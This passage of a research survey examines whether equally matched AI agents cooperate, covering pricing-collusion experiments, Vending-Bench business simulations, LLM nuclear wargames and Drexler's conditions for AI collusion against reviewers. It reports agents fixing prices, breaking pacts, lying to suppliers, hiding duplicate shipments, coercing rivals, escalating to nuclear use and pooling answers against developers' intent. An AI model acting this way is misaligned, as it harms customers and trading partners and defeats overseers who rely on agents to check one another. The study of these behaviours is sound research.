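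Anagnou and Salge suggest giving the same models vague instructions in some runs and explicit payoffs in others, and comparing models before and after the training that makes them helpful. Researchers could also replay logs from deployed systems with some of the channels between agents cut, and see which patterns persist. They would need to measure what agents do, because an agent may apologize and promise to change when punished, then carry on as before.

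## Pricing experiments with matched and mismatched agents

Unlike the games with shared resources, markets have customers, outsiders who pay more when sellers cooperate. A pricing experiment can therefore show whether matched agents cooperate more than mismatched ones and how much their cooperation costs customers.

Most of the experiments below use the same small market. Each unit costs a seller $1, and the sellers set prices at the same moment each round without talking to each other. If seller i charges pᵢ, it wins a share of the customers equal to

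qᵢ = exp((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / (1 + Σⱼ exp((2 − pⱼ)/0.25)),

and earns (pᵢ − 1)qᵢ. The 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy nothing. With two sellers, the competitive price is about $1.47, and the price that maximizes their joint profit, the monopoly price, is about $1.92. If both charge $1.80, customers pay 22 per cent more than the competitive price, and the share who buy nothing rises from 6 to 18 per cent.

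### Sellers that answer price cuts

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put two Q-learning programs in this market. A Q-learner keeps a table of how much profit it expects, now and later, from each price it could charge after each pair of prices in the previous round. After every round it corrects one entry:

Q(s, p) ← (1 − α)Q(s, p) + α[π + δ max Q(s′, p′)].

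Here s is the previous pair of prices, s′ the new pair, π the profit just earned, and α the speed of learning. The maximum is over the prices p′ that the program could charge next. At first the program tries many prices at random, then fewer over time.

The two programs learned to charge more than the competitive price, although nobody had told them to. Calvano and colleagues then forced one of them to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and both prices climbed back over the following rounds. This response is much milder than permanent retaliation, but it works on the same principle.

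Q-learners need a very long training period, which is impractical for a real shop. Language models avoid this problem because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) used copies of GPT-4 as the two sellers. Each agent saw up to 100 rounds of past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave itself notes. The agents were instructed to maximize long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or retaliation. The researchers ran the 300-round market 21 times with each of two prompts, and both led to prices above the competitive level. Sellers earned close to monopoly profits under the prompt that repeated the importance of profit. They set lower prices under the prompt that included a reminder that lower prices sell more units.

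The agents also responded slightly to each other's price cuts. With the more profitable prompt, an agent's price was about 1 cent lower after a round in which its rival's was 10 cents lower, compared with about a fifth of a cent with the other prompt. Roughly half of any change in an agent's own price carried over to the next round with the more profitable prompt. Retaliation this mild could hardly deter an agent that had measured it, but an agent might still avoid cutting its price because it expected harsher retaliation.

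Fish and colleagues tested whether worrying about price wars affects an agent's prices. They rewound the simulation and replaced the agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged about 4 cents more on average, or 5 per cent of the monopoly mark-up. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by about the same amount. These effects are small, and only 239 of some 88,000 sentences in the agents' original plans mentioned price wars. According to the August 2026 version of the paper, GPT-5.2 also reached high prices, and so did sellers that faced unequal demand or used different pricing agents.

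### Which kinds of mismatch lower the price

Keppo and colleagues varied several kinds of parity one at a time, using agents that ran on a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Patient agents were instructed to use a discount factor of 0.95, and short-sighted agents a factor of 0. Each pairing played ten games. A game ended when the prices had stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 rounds, or at round 1,000.

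| Sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | $1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% |
| Both patient, but only one sees its rival's past prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| Patient agent and a Q-learner that has stopped learning | $1.51 | 2% |
| Patient agent and a Q-learner that is still learning | $1.58 | 8% |
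| Both patient, one with 32 billion parameters and one with 14 billion | $1.78 | 21% |

The pair with unequal patience charged 18 cents less than the more patient of the two equal pairs, mostly because its average patience was lower. If only the average mattered, it would have charged $1.64, halfway between the equal pairs' prices. It charged $1.62, so inequality itself accounts for about 2 cents of the difference. When Keppo and colleagues repeated these three pairings with GPT-5-mini, the unequal pair charged $2.00, well above the halfway point of $1.68. Equal data appeared to help sellers cooperate, and equal capability appeared to make little difference.

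In theory, the unequal pair should have ended up at $1.47, because a seller with a discount factor of 0 undercuts any high price. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the short-sighted agent did charge less than its partner, $1.60 against $1.65, but the patient agent accepted the difference to avoid a price war.

Unequal access to data may itself harm cooperation. In one run, the seller that could see its rival's prices began by raising its own price. The other seller couldn't see this and stayed at $1.60, so the first settled at $1.55, just below it. Keppo and colleagues didn't test two sellers who both lacked the data, so some of the drop may come from having less information overall. Two results with Q-learners suggest that the inequality matters too. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* cites work in which imperfect monitoring weakened collusion only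 modestly. In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, Ye (2025) let one or both sellers see whether demand was high before setting a price. When both could see it, moderately patient sellers learned to keep prices up when demand was low and to charge less when it was high, which reduced the temptation to undercut. When only one could see it, the other treated the high-demand discounts as cheating, and the resulting price wars kept prices low in every round.

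The Q-learners in the table had already trained against each other. Their prices fluctuated in ways that the language model could not steer. None of these pairs settled on a price, so the 2 and 8 per cent refer to the lower of the two prices in the last round. Keppo and colleagues describe collusion here as entirely disrupted, although the 8 per cent is slightly higher than the figure for the pair with unequal data.

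A larger model paired with a smaller one took 458 rounds to settle, compared with 195 for two equals. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the larger model held its price near $1.82 for most of the first 344 rounds, while the smaller one experimented and gradually moved towards that price. The larger model then dropped to $1.75, just under its partner's $1.80. By the market's formula, that gave it about 15 per cent more profit than its partner, and both still earned far more than they would have under competition. The experiment shows that a capability gap of this size didn't protect customers, but it included no pairs of two smaller models, so it can't show how the smaller model behaves among equals.

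Parity looks bad for customers here. Two equally patient, equally informed sellers charged the highest prices of any pair, so a regulator who wanted low prices would prefer a market with some short-sighted or poorly informed firms.

### More sellers

Keppo and colleagues also ran markets with three, four and five patient agents. They report prices 36, 11 and 3 per cent above the competitive level, but they measure all three against $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Adding sellers makes a market more competitive even if nobody colludes, so the table instead uses the competitive and monopoly prices that the demand formula gives for each number of sellers.

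| Sellers | Competitive price | Price they charged | Monopoly price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.47 | $1.80 | $1.92 | 22% |
| 3 | $1.37 | $2.00 | $2.00 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.33 | $1.63 | $2.05 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.31 | $1.51 | $2.10 | 15% |

Three sellers reached the monopoly price exactly. Five did not settle within 1,000 rounds, but even the lowest of their final prices was 15 per cent too high on average.

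Groups of four and five sellers seem to have done worse because they had trouble finding a price they could all expect each other to keep. The agents' written reasons fit this, since those in the five-seller market wrote a lot about being undercut. Lack of patience doesn't explain the result. With permanent retaliation, two sellers need a discount factor of about 0.39 to sustain the monopoly price and five need about 0.62, both far below the 0.95 in the instructions.

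### Four companies' models in one market

Companies are likely to buy pricing agents from different suppliers. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested matched and mixed groups of agents, using the cheapest current models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. Four sellers shared the market, with all four running the same model, two running one model and two another, or each running a different model. Lee ran each of the eleven possible combinations 20 times for 200 rounds.

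Lee measures collusion as the share of the possible extra profit that sellers captured, where 0 per cent is the competitive profit and 100 per cent is the monopoly profit. The third column shows what a mixed market would have earned if its result had been the average of the results from its models' own markets.

| Sellers' models | Extra profit captured | Average of the models' own markets | Average price |
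|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 79% | – | $1.91 |
| Gemini only | 72% | – | $2.29 |
| DeepSeek only | 24% | – | $1.51 |
| GPT only | −15% | – | $2.62 |
| Gemini and Claude | 92% | 76% | $2.08 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 73% | 48% | $1.82 |
| Gemini and GPT | 35% | 29% | $2.06 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 33% | 52% | $1.56 |
| Claude and GPT | −4% | 32% | $1.55 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −11% | 4% | $1.55 |
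| All four | 2% | 40% | $1.41 |

In the first four rows the sellers are equal in every respect, yet they captured anything from 79 per cent of the extra profit to none of it. Differences in the incentive to cooperate can't explain this, because every seller faced the same payoffs. At the monopoly price each earns 0.20 a round. One that cuts to $1.50 while the others hold earns 0.34, and under competition each earns 0.08. The patience threshold is therefore

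δ ≥ (0.34 − 0.20)/(0.34 − 0.08) ≈ 0.54.

The most profitable price cut, to about $1.61, would raise it only to 0.56. Lee told all the agents to maximize cumulative profit over a game of unknown length, so any of them had enough reason to cooperate if it expected price cuts to be punished.

The mixed markets captured 31 per cent of the extra profit and the uniform ones 40 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Mixing Gemini with Claude or DeepSeek seems to have raised prices and profits, while mixing Claude with DeepSeek seems to have lowered them. None of these effects is statistically reliable on its own after Lee corrects for testing seven of them. The evidence is strongest for the market with all four models, where the drop survives the correction on one of Lee's two tests and was almost the same in both batches of runs.

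Opening prices explain much of the pattern. Every Gemini seller opened at $3.00 and every Claude seller at $2.50. Both lowered their prices quickly, then almost stopped changing them after about 30 rounds. Markets with two Gemini sellers started high and tended to settle at high prices. GPT sellers never stopped adjusting their prices, and two of them were enough to keep most markets from settling.

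Low profits do not prove that customers are being treated well, because sellers can also earn little by charging too much. The GPT sellers did this, and earned less than competing sellers would have. Their prices drifted well past the monopoly price in 14 of their 20 uniform markets, and their customers were slightly worse off than under a monopoly. Keppo and colleagues' patient GPT-5-mini pair also charged too much, averaging $2.31. By the demand formula, two sellers at that price earn about 0.24 each, hardly more than the 0.22 they would earn at the competitive price, while their customers pay 57 per cent more.

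### How unequal sellers share the gains

In Lee's mixed markets, the model that did most to keep prices up earned less than the ones that followed it. Gemini sellers averaged $1.85 against DeepSeek's $1.79, and that 6-cent gap shifted more than a quarter of the possible extra profit per seller from Gemini to DeepSeek. DeepSeek out-earned Claude, Claude out-earned Gemini, and all three out-earned GPT. In Keppo and colleagues' leader–follower run, the leader eventually priced below its follower and took the larger share, so leading doesn't always cost the leader money. In both cases, the seller that did better was slightly cheaper than a partner that didn't respond.

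*The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion* (Martin, Normann and colleagues, 2025) looked at sellers whose costs differ. Two Q-learners played a Cournot game, in which firms choose how much to produce and the total determines the price. The experiment began with equal costs and widened the gap in six steps, with 1,000 simulations at each. Under competition, the two firms would have produced 48 units between them at every step. They produced around 40, so customers paid more whether or not the firms' costs were equal.

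The firms split their profits in roughly the same ratio as their fallback profits, which are what each could earn if the other produced as much as possible. This is close to Powell's condition for peace between states, that each side's share should match what it could get by fighting.

Martin and colleagues conclude that unequal markets are relatively more collusive, but this depends on their benchmark, the output that would maximize joint profit. That benchmark rises from 36 units for equal firms to 45 for the most unequal pair, because the cheaper firm would then produce everything. Equal firms produced more than the benchmark, and very unequal firms produced less. However, actual output rose slightly as the cost gap widened, so customers did a little better with unequal firms. The most unequal pair also made no more joint profit than it would have under competition, because the higher-cost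 firm kept producing.

Firms can also be unequal in how they learn. Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025), in *Beyond Human Intervention*, had two Q-learners stop experimenting at different speeds. High profits for both became hard to achieve, and the learner that kept experimenting longer could exploit the one that had settled. Weis and colleagues saw something similar in the prisoner's dilemma, where an agent that was still learning extorted one that had stopped.

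### High prices with no threat behind them

Some economists doubt that these programs collude at all. A Q-learner may stop experimenting before it learns that cutting its price would raise its profit, and so keep charging a high price. Abada and Lambin (2023) showed that outcomes which look collusive can arise this way. If that is what usually happens, the experiments provide little evidence about norms, because the programs are not keeping prices high to avoid punishment.

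If high prices depend on punishment, they should disappear when the programs have no memory, because a seller that doesn't know last round's prices can't punish a cut. In Martin and colleagues' simulations, firms without memory produced almost the competitive output. Martin and colleagues also forced firms with memory to make the most profitable one-time deviation available, and in more than 60 per cent of simulations neither firm could gain by it. These results are good evidence that punishment mattered in their market, though in the other simulations, fewer than 40 per cent, at least one firm could have gained by deviating. In theoretical work, *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) finds that longer memory raises the level of collusion that learning firms expect, though their actual earnings can vary.

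Grondin and colleagues repeated Calvano's test and found the same response to a forced price cut. They then forced one seller to raise its price for a round. The other seller again cut its price, though it could have won customers by leaving its price unchanged. When they held one seller's price permanently just above the competitive level, the other didn't lower its price enough and lost most of its customers. The apparent punishment may partly be a pattern of cutting and then restoring prices after any disturbance.

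Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion*, suggests a stricter test. Any competitor lowers its price when a rival does, because doing so is profitable. Only a seller that cuts its price further than would maximize its short-term profit is clearly trying to discipline its rival. Dorner thought that self-learning programs were unlikely to collude in real, complicated markets, partly because they would struggle to understand each other. Language models have since removed much of the practical difficulty, but the test is still useful.

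Lee's sellers mostly fail this test. After round 30, a Gemini seller that had just been undercut lowered its price in the next round only 22 per cent of the time, and a Claude seller 18 per cent. If a cut set off a permanent price war one time in five, the patience threshold with the payoffs above would be about 0.85 instead of 0.54, and these sellers' responses were far milder than a permanent war. Their prices stayed high mainly because few of them tried to cut. In 4 of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the sellers stayed at their opening price of $3.00, where each earned less than half the competitive profit, and described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium. Any one of them could have gained by charging less, so language models can evidently explore too little as well.

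The distinction hardly matters to customers, who pay the same price either way, but it matters for the parity argument, which is that equals keep a norm going by punishing those who break it. The Q-learning experiments offer some support for that argument. For language models, the evidence of high prices is much stronger than the evidence of punishment. Agents that can send messages may behave differently, and some in the Vending-Bench business simulation openly agreed on prices.

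### Instructions against penalties

If matched sellers tend to raise prices, someone outside the market may have to stop them. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways to stop them. Two firms run by language models sold two products over many rounds, choosing how much of each to make. In earlier work by Lin and colleagues, GPT models in this game had divided the market, each giving up the product that the other could make more cheaply.

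Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in three matched pairs and three mixed ones, with 90 runs under each of three conditions. In the first, the pairs had no rules. In the second, their instructions banned collusion. In the third, a separate program checked the public market results for signs of coordination and applied penalties from a published list, without altering the firms' decisions.

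Half of the runs with no rules ended in severe collusion, compared with 5.6 per cent of those with monitoring and penalties. The average collusion score fell from 3.1 to 1.8. A written ban made no reliable difference. The same six pairings appeared under all three arrangements, so the drop was due to the penalties, not to how the firms were matched. Lee reports that the mixed pairs in this study colluded about as much as the matched ones.

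Instructions worked much better for Keppo and colleagues. When they told GPT-5 Mini sellers to avoid collusion, the prices set by patient pairs fell from $2.31 to $1.04, barely above cost. One of the three models in the other study was also GPT-5 Mini, so the choice of model can't be the whole explanation. The games differed, the wording of the instructions probably did too, and Keppo and colleagues had only five runs of each kind. At prices that close to cost, the sellers were also giving up profits they could have earned without colluding. A company has little reason to give its agent such an instruction, and a regulator would find it hard to check whether it had.

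*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) proposes a method, CURB, that targets the threat of punishment sustaining high prices. It might do little about prices like those in Lee's frozen markets, where almost no agents made threats.

An outside program restrained the agents with penalties, which supports Hobbes more than Brin. Brin relies on rivals to police each other, but these rivals were gaining from the high prices. The program had no share in the profits and had the power to take some away.

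### Pricing software at petrol stations

Real markets offer some evidence that matching affects profit margins. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations as they adopted pricing software. According to Lee's summary, where two stations competed, margins rose after both had adopted the software, but not when only one had. This result would be expected if two programs can learn to keep prices up together but one can't do it alone.

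The study can't show that collusion caused the rise. Stations chose whether to adopt, and those that did may have differed from the rest in other ways. Grondin and colleagues point out that a new system may also be better at setting prices, which would raise margins without any coordination, though this doesn't easily explain why stations that adopted alone gained nothing. The study also doesn't show which algorithms the stations used, so two stations with software may have been using quite different ones.

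A mismatch between sellers can also raise real prices. Brown and MacKay (2023) found that when some sellers can change their prices faster than others, all of them charge more. A slow seller gains little by undercutting a rival that can match its price within the hour.

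## Long simulations of business rivalry and military crisis

The sellers in most pricing experiments can only set a price. In longer, less restricted simulations, agents can also bargain, trade, form alliances, break promises and attack, so researchers can see what agents that start as equals do when they are able to end that equality. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes that agents currently have trouble when they must treat each other as distinct, long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy, which is the situation the parity argument assumes.

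Long runs are expensive, so researchers often have only a handful of games to study, and luck can decide any one of them. Petersson found in *Vending-Bench* (2025) that even models that usually made a profit had runs in which they misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, and they rarely recovered. Games also differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference caused a result.

### Vending machines at one location

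In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a language model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year, trying to make as much money as it can. The agent finds wholesalers online, haggles with them by email, sets prices and handles complaints. A simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Vending-Bench Arena puts several agents' machines at the same location. The agents can email, pay and trade with each other, but Andon Labs scores each one only on its own bank balance.

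The agents start with equal resources and the same rules, but they differ in capability. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives average solo-run balances of $14,428 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and $9,235 for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. It also reports that one simulated year with Opus 5.5 costs $476 in fees, which explains why there are so few games.

Andon Labs ran several rounds of the arena in 2026, mostly with new models each time.

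| Round | Agents | Games | Collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 | – | Opus 4.6 organized a price agreement that all the others joined |
| June | Fable 5, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | 5 | Fable 5 started every cartel, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations, GPT-5.5 never did |
| July | Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | 6 | Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in every game |
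| September | Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | 4 | None |

In the February agreement, the four agents settled on $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, according to Claude World. The next Claude models varied in how often they fixed prices. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 did so less often than its predecessors. In one run, it considered whether a rival might report it, decided that the rules allowed price coordination, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 per cent.

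Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least that large would still appear by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also had more opportunities to collude because it sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents. Even after adjusting for volume, it sent emails about coordination at more than twice Opus 4.8's rate.

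### Broken pacts in July, no cartels in September

In the July games, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, broke one. These totals don't account for how many agreements each agent made.

Miranda (2026), in *Una IA gestionó un negocio sin supervisión humana y eligió mentir, amenazar*, reports that in one game Opus 5 promised Kimi K3 a pact for the whole year, broke it after 12 days, and waited a week before admitting it. In another game, Opus 5 sent an email proposing an end to the price war while planning to keep cutting the prices of its most profitable products.

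Impatience doesn't easily explain the broken pact. Customers in the arena almost always buy the cheapest option. Suppose that two sellers split the customers at the agreed price, that a seller who undercuts takes nearly all of them, and that a price war leaves neither with any profit. The pact is then worth keeping if the daily discount factor δ is at least 0.5. If the victim takes a week to notice, δ⁷ must be at least 0.5, so δ itself must be at least about 0.91. An agent with most of the year left should have a δ well above that. Perhaps Opus 5 didn't expect retaliation, or perhaps the pact was worth little because GPT-5.6 Sol could undercut both of them.

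By September, the cartels had gone. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, and neither of its rivals colluded. Cartels had formed in all six of Opus 5's games but in none of Opus 5.5's four. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a split like that would arise by chance about once in 200 times. But the rivals had also changed, and a cartel needs at least two willing members, so Opus 5.5's repeated rejections are better evidence that the model itself had changed.

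Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 both started level with their rivals, so equal starting positions can't explain why Opus 5 colluded and Opus 5.5 didn't. Capability might have played some part. In solo runs, Opus 5 earned 16 per cent more than GPT-5.6 Sol, while GPT-6 Sol earned 56 per cent more than Opus 5.5, so at least two of the July rivals were closer in ability. But a single comparison between different sets of models is very weak evidence, and any cooperation that parity encouraged in July came at customers' expense.

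The cartels didn't reliably benefit the agents that promoted them. Fable 5 finished behind both of its rivals in June. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) lists a record $11,182 as Opus 5's result in the July competition, but Andon Labs gives that figure as the model's average from solo runs. GPT-5.6 Sol won the July games. An agent outside a cartel can benefit from it because its rivals' high prices are easy to undercut.

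The September agents avoided collusion but were still dishonest with outsiders. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower amounts. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for. xAI's Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments, and it refused most customer refunds. To exclude honest mistakes, Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure at the time or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up.

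### Agents that tried to end the equality

Some agents used trade to gain power over a rival. Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer, which it described as "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". A seller that buys its stock from a rival may lose its supplies if it answers the rival's price cut with one of its own. The rival can also demand a larger share of the profits.

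Opus 5 used wholesale trade in a similar way, offering rivals discounts if they kept to agreed retail prices. Futurism reported that Opus 4.6 had earlier steered competitors towards expensive suppliers and charged them high mark-ups when they badly needed stock.

Opus 4.8 used an existing inequality to enforce a cartel's price agreement. It told the other agents that it and a partner had "far deeper reserves" and that a third seller would "bleed out first" in a price war. The threat was credible because the third seller was poorer and outnumbered.

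The vending agents started out equal but didn't stay that way, even when none of them colluded. In September, GPT-6 Sol finished the year with an average of $10,530, about a third more than Grok 4.7's $7,930. Like the firms in Wiseman's price wars, the agents had strong reasons to get ahead and none to preserve parity.

### Orders to make money and reports nobody acted on

Andon Labs tells each agent that its main goal is to maximize its profits and bank balance, and that it will be judged solely on the balance. Some commenters compare the agents' lying to bluffing in a board game and say a competent human would play the same way. Others reply that an honest model wouldn't lie, however it was judged. The instruction can't explain why GPT-5.5 turned down every cartel that Opus 4.8 would join, since both had the same goal. But it does mean the games show how agents behave under strong pressure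 to make money, and they may behave very differently without it.

The wording of the task could affect whether agents cooperate. TechRepublic describes the July task as making more money than the other models. An agent that only wants a large balance has reason to join a cartel that raises everyone's profits. But one trying to beat its rivals gains nothing from a cartel that raises all profits equally, and breaking a promise in a way that costs a rival $100 helps it as much as earning another $100.

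The agents could report each other to management, which partly tests Brin's idea of informers. GPT-5.6 Sol refused Opus 5's conditional discounts and repeatedly reported it. But every report got the same automatic reply, that it "may or may not be acted upon", and management never acted. Opus 5 still colluded in all six games. In one run, it reasoned that it could ignore refund requests because it saw no clear penalty. Across the six games, it refunded customers $8.54, while GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655.

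Opus 4.8, by contrast, once declined to collude because it was "probably against the rules". Andon Labs thinks it refused more out of fear of the consequences than out of ethics. A manager that could fine cheaters might therefore have deterred some of these agents, as penalties did in the experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues. Andon Labs could test this by running the same games with a manager that acts on some of the reports.

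The models also often realized that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". In one run, it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing the same thing under the name of market stabilization. It refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5's limits depend on how easily someone could detect the misconduct, though it warns against reading too much into one evaluation.

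An agent may behave worse than it would in a real business if it knows that the customers are imaginary, or better if it suspects a test. The rates of collusion in these games could therefore be higher or lower than they would be in real markets.

### Nuclear crises between language models

A nuclear state can ruin a rival in one move, far faster than a vending machine business, which usually takes months. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. Developers have since released much more capable models.

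Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and chose what they would actually do, without knowing the other's choice. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a side's action with a more aggressive one, and only that side knew it was an accident.

The two states were unequal in ways that partly offset each other. One had better technology, while the other had stronger conventional forces and a leader who tolerated more risk. Payne didn't compare this pair with two identical states or with a very lopsided pair, so the study can't show whether parity made war more or less likely.

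The table shows how often each model reached three levels of escalation and how many games it won against other models. The escalation figures include both sides of each model's game against itself.

| Model | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | All-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
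| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games. This figure may overstate how often the models used the weapons, because Payne counts every action at or above that level, and some higher actions are only threats. In one game, Claude chose a strategic nuclear threat and described it as "staying below actual nuclear use".

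In about 650 decisions, no model chose any of the eight options that involved some concession. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. Threats rarely made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions, and after 18 per cent of those at or above the level of tactical nuclear use.

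The games between copies of one model are the study's closest test of equal capability. Two copies of Claude reached the nuclear level on turn 4 and finished their game on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, such as raising the alert level. Each model played itself only once, and the scenarios differed. But in the scenario the GPT-5.2 copies played, Claude and Gemini reached the level of strategic nuclear threats within 16 turns, so the scenario can't explain all of GPT-5.2's restraint.

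GPT-5.2's restraint made it vulnerable. In the games without deadlines, it had the stronger nuclear arsenal (57 per cent against 43 per cent), but it lost every game against another model because its opponents had learned that it wouldn't use its weapons. An agent gains little from the power to retaliate if nobody expects it to act. Training a model to avoid harm could therefore make it less able to deter its peers, even if they are equally capable. Payne suspects that training on human ratings caused GPT-5.2's restraint, but acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove it.

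The models' announcements were also a poor basis for trust. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time. At the middle levels, where nuclear weapons came into play, its actions went further than its announcements 70 per cent of the time. Its opponents could see this pattern in its record but failed to adapt.

### What deadlines changed

GPT-5.2 escalated much further if it knew when the game would end. Its median peak on Payne's escalation scale, which runs up to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. It went from losing all four of its games against other models to winning six out of eight.

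In one game, GPT-5.2 spent 18 turns building a reputation for restraint. On turn 19, with the deadline close and defeat likely, it chose a broad nuclear campaign, which an accident turned into all-out war. Its opponent, Gemini, had predicted a conventional attack. The nuclear attack fits the theory of repeated games, which predicts more defection near a known end. Half of the 12 games with deadlines ended within two turns of the limit.

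All three cases of all-out war happened in games with deadlines. Gemini chose all-out war in one case. In the other two, GPT-5.2 made choices that were already extreme, and accidents raised them to the top of the scale.

Payne notes that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, such as a threat to a regime's survival or fear of a first strike. The stakes in those scenarios may have caused some of the change. Running the same crisis with and without a deadline would separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the stakes.

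### Reading policy from games

According to Payne, other studies also found models quick to escalate. Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave models and national security experts the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, but the models' choices depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario.

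Payne also cites work on Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players lead the great powers of Europe before the First World War. The powers start roughly matched, and players need allies to make progress. Language models negotiated impressively and also deceived other players. But Diplomacy rewards well-timed betrayal, so deception there may show that a model understands the rules, not that it would be dishonest elsewhere.

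Scoring creates a similar problem in the nuclear games. In a real crisis, two leaders may both back down and each consider the outcome a success. Payne's games always had a winner, decided by the final balance between the two sides if neither collapsed. A model that made concessions therefore moved closer to defeat, which may be why no model made any.

The models were also acting out roles. Payne's briefing described one leader as unpredictable, and Gemini's talk of using its unpredictability as a weapon partly echoes that description. In the scenarios about a rising power, the models were told that the opportunity might not come again. Payne found now-or-never reasoning in all of these games and treats it as support for power-transition theory, but the models had already been given the idea in the scenario.

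It is hard to say how much more readily these models would use nuclear weapons than people would. No state has used them in a crisis between great powers, but Payne points out that this record covers only about 80 years and leaders may never have faced enough pressure to break the taboo. Having people play the same 21 games would give a fairer comparison, although they too would know that nobody could die.

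Payne says that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, but defence ministries are already exploring their use as advisers. GPT-5.2's change in behaviour under deadlines is worrying in an adviser, even if the crises were unrealistic. A ministry that had tested it only in the games without deadlines would have concluded that it was too cautious.

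## Agents that join forces against human rules

The last step of the parity argument is that equal AIs will check each other on behalf of humans. Companies already rely on something like this when they have agents review each other's code or grade each other's work. But an agent that sees a peer break a rule can ignore the violation or break the rule too, instead of reporting it. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx et al., 2026) reported that agents apparently run by OpenAI had pooled answers to their tasks in ways their developers did not intend.

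### Drexler's case for dividing the work

The engineer Eric Drexler thinks people can use very capable AIs safely without trusting any of them. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes having several different systems suggest answers while others look for faults in them. A deceptive answer would then survive only if every critic went along with it. Drexler's later essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, adapted from that report, lists what makes collusion easier or harder.

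| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|
| Only a few agents have to take part | Many agents have to take part |
| It still works if some agents drop out | It fails if any agent drops out |
| The agents have similar histories and goals | The agents have different histories and opposed goals |
| Any two agents can communicate | Information flows only through limited channels |
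| The agents deal with each other repeatedly and see what the others do | Each agent makes a single decision and sees little |
| All the agents know that these conditions hold | The agents lack this knowledge |

Drexler argues that developers have ordinary reasons to choose the conditions on the right. For example, different critics catch different mistakes, and a model that starts each task fresh gives more consistent results.

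Equal strength isn't on the list. Drexler wants to avoid repeated dealings and visible actions, but in the theory of repeated games these conditions let equals sustain a norm. Brin wants AIs to have lasting identities and reputations, whereas Drexler would often deny them any memory of past dealings. Conditions that help AIs develop norms among themselves may therefore also help them collude.

Similarity matters because it makes agents' decisions less independent. Suppose twenty AIs could gain by hiding something, and each has a 10 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that all twenty stay silent is about 12 per cent if they decide independently, but 90 per cent if they are copies that always decide alike.

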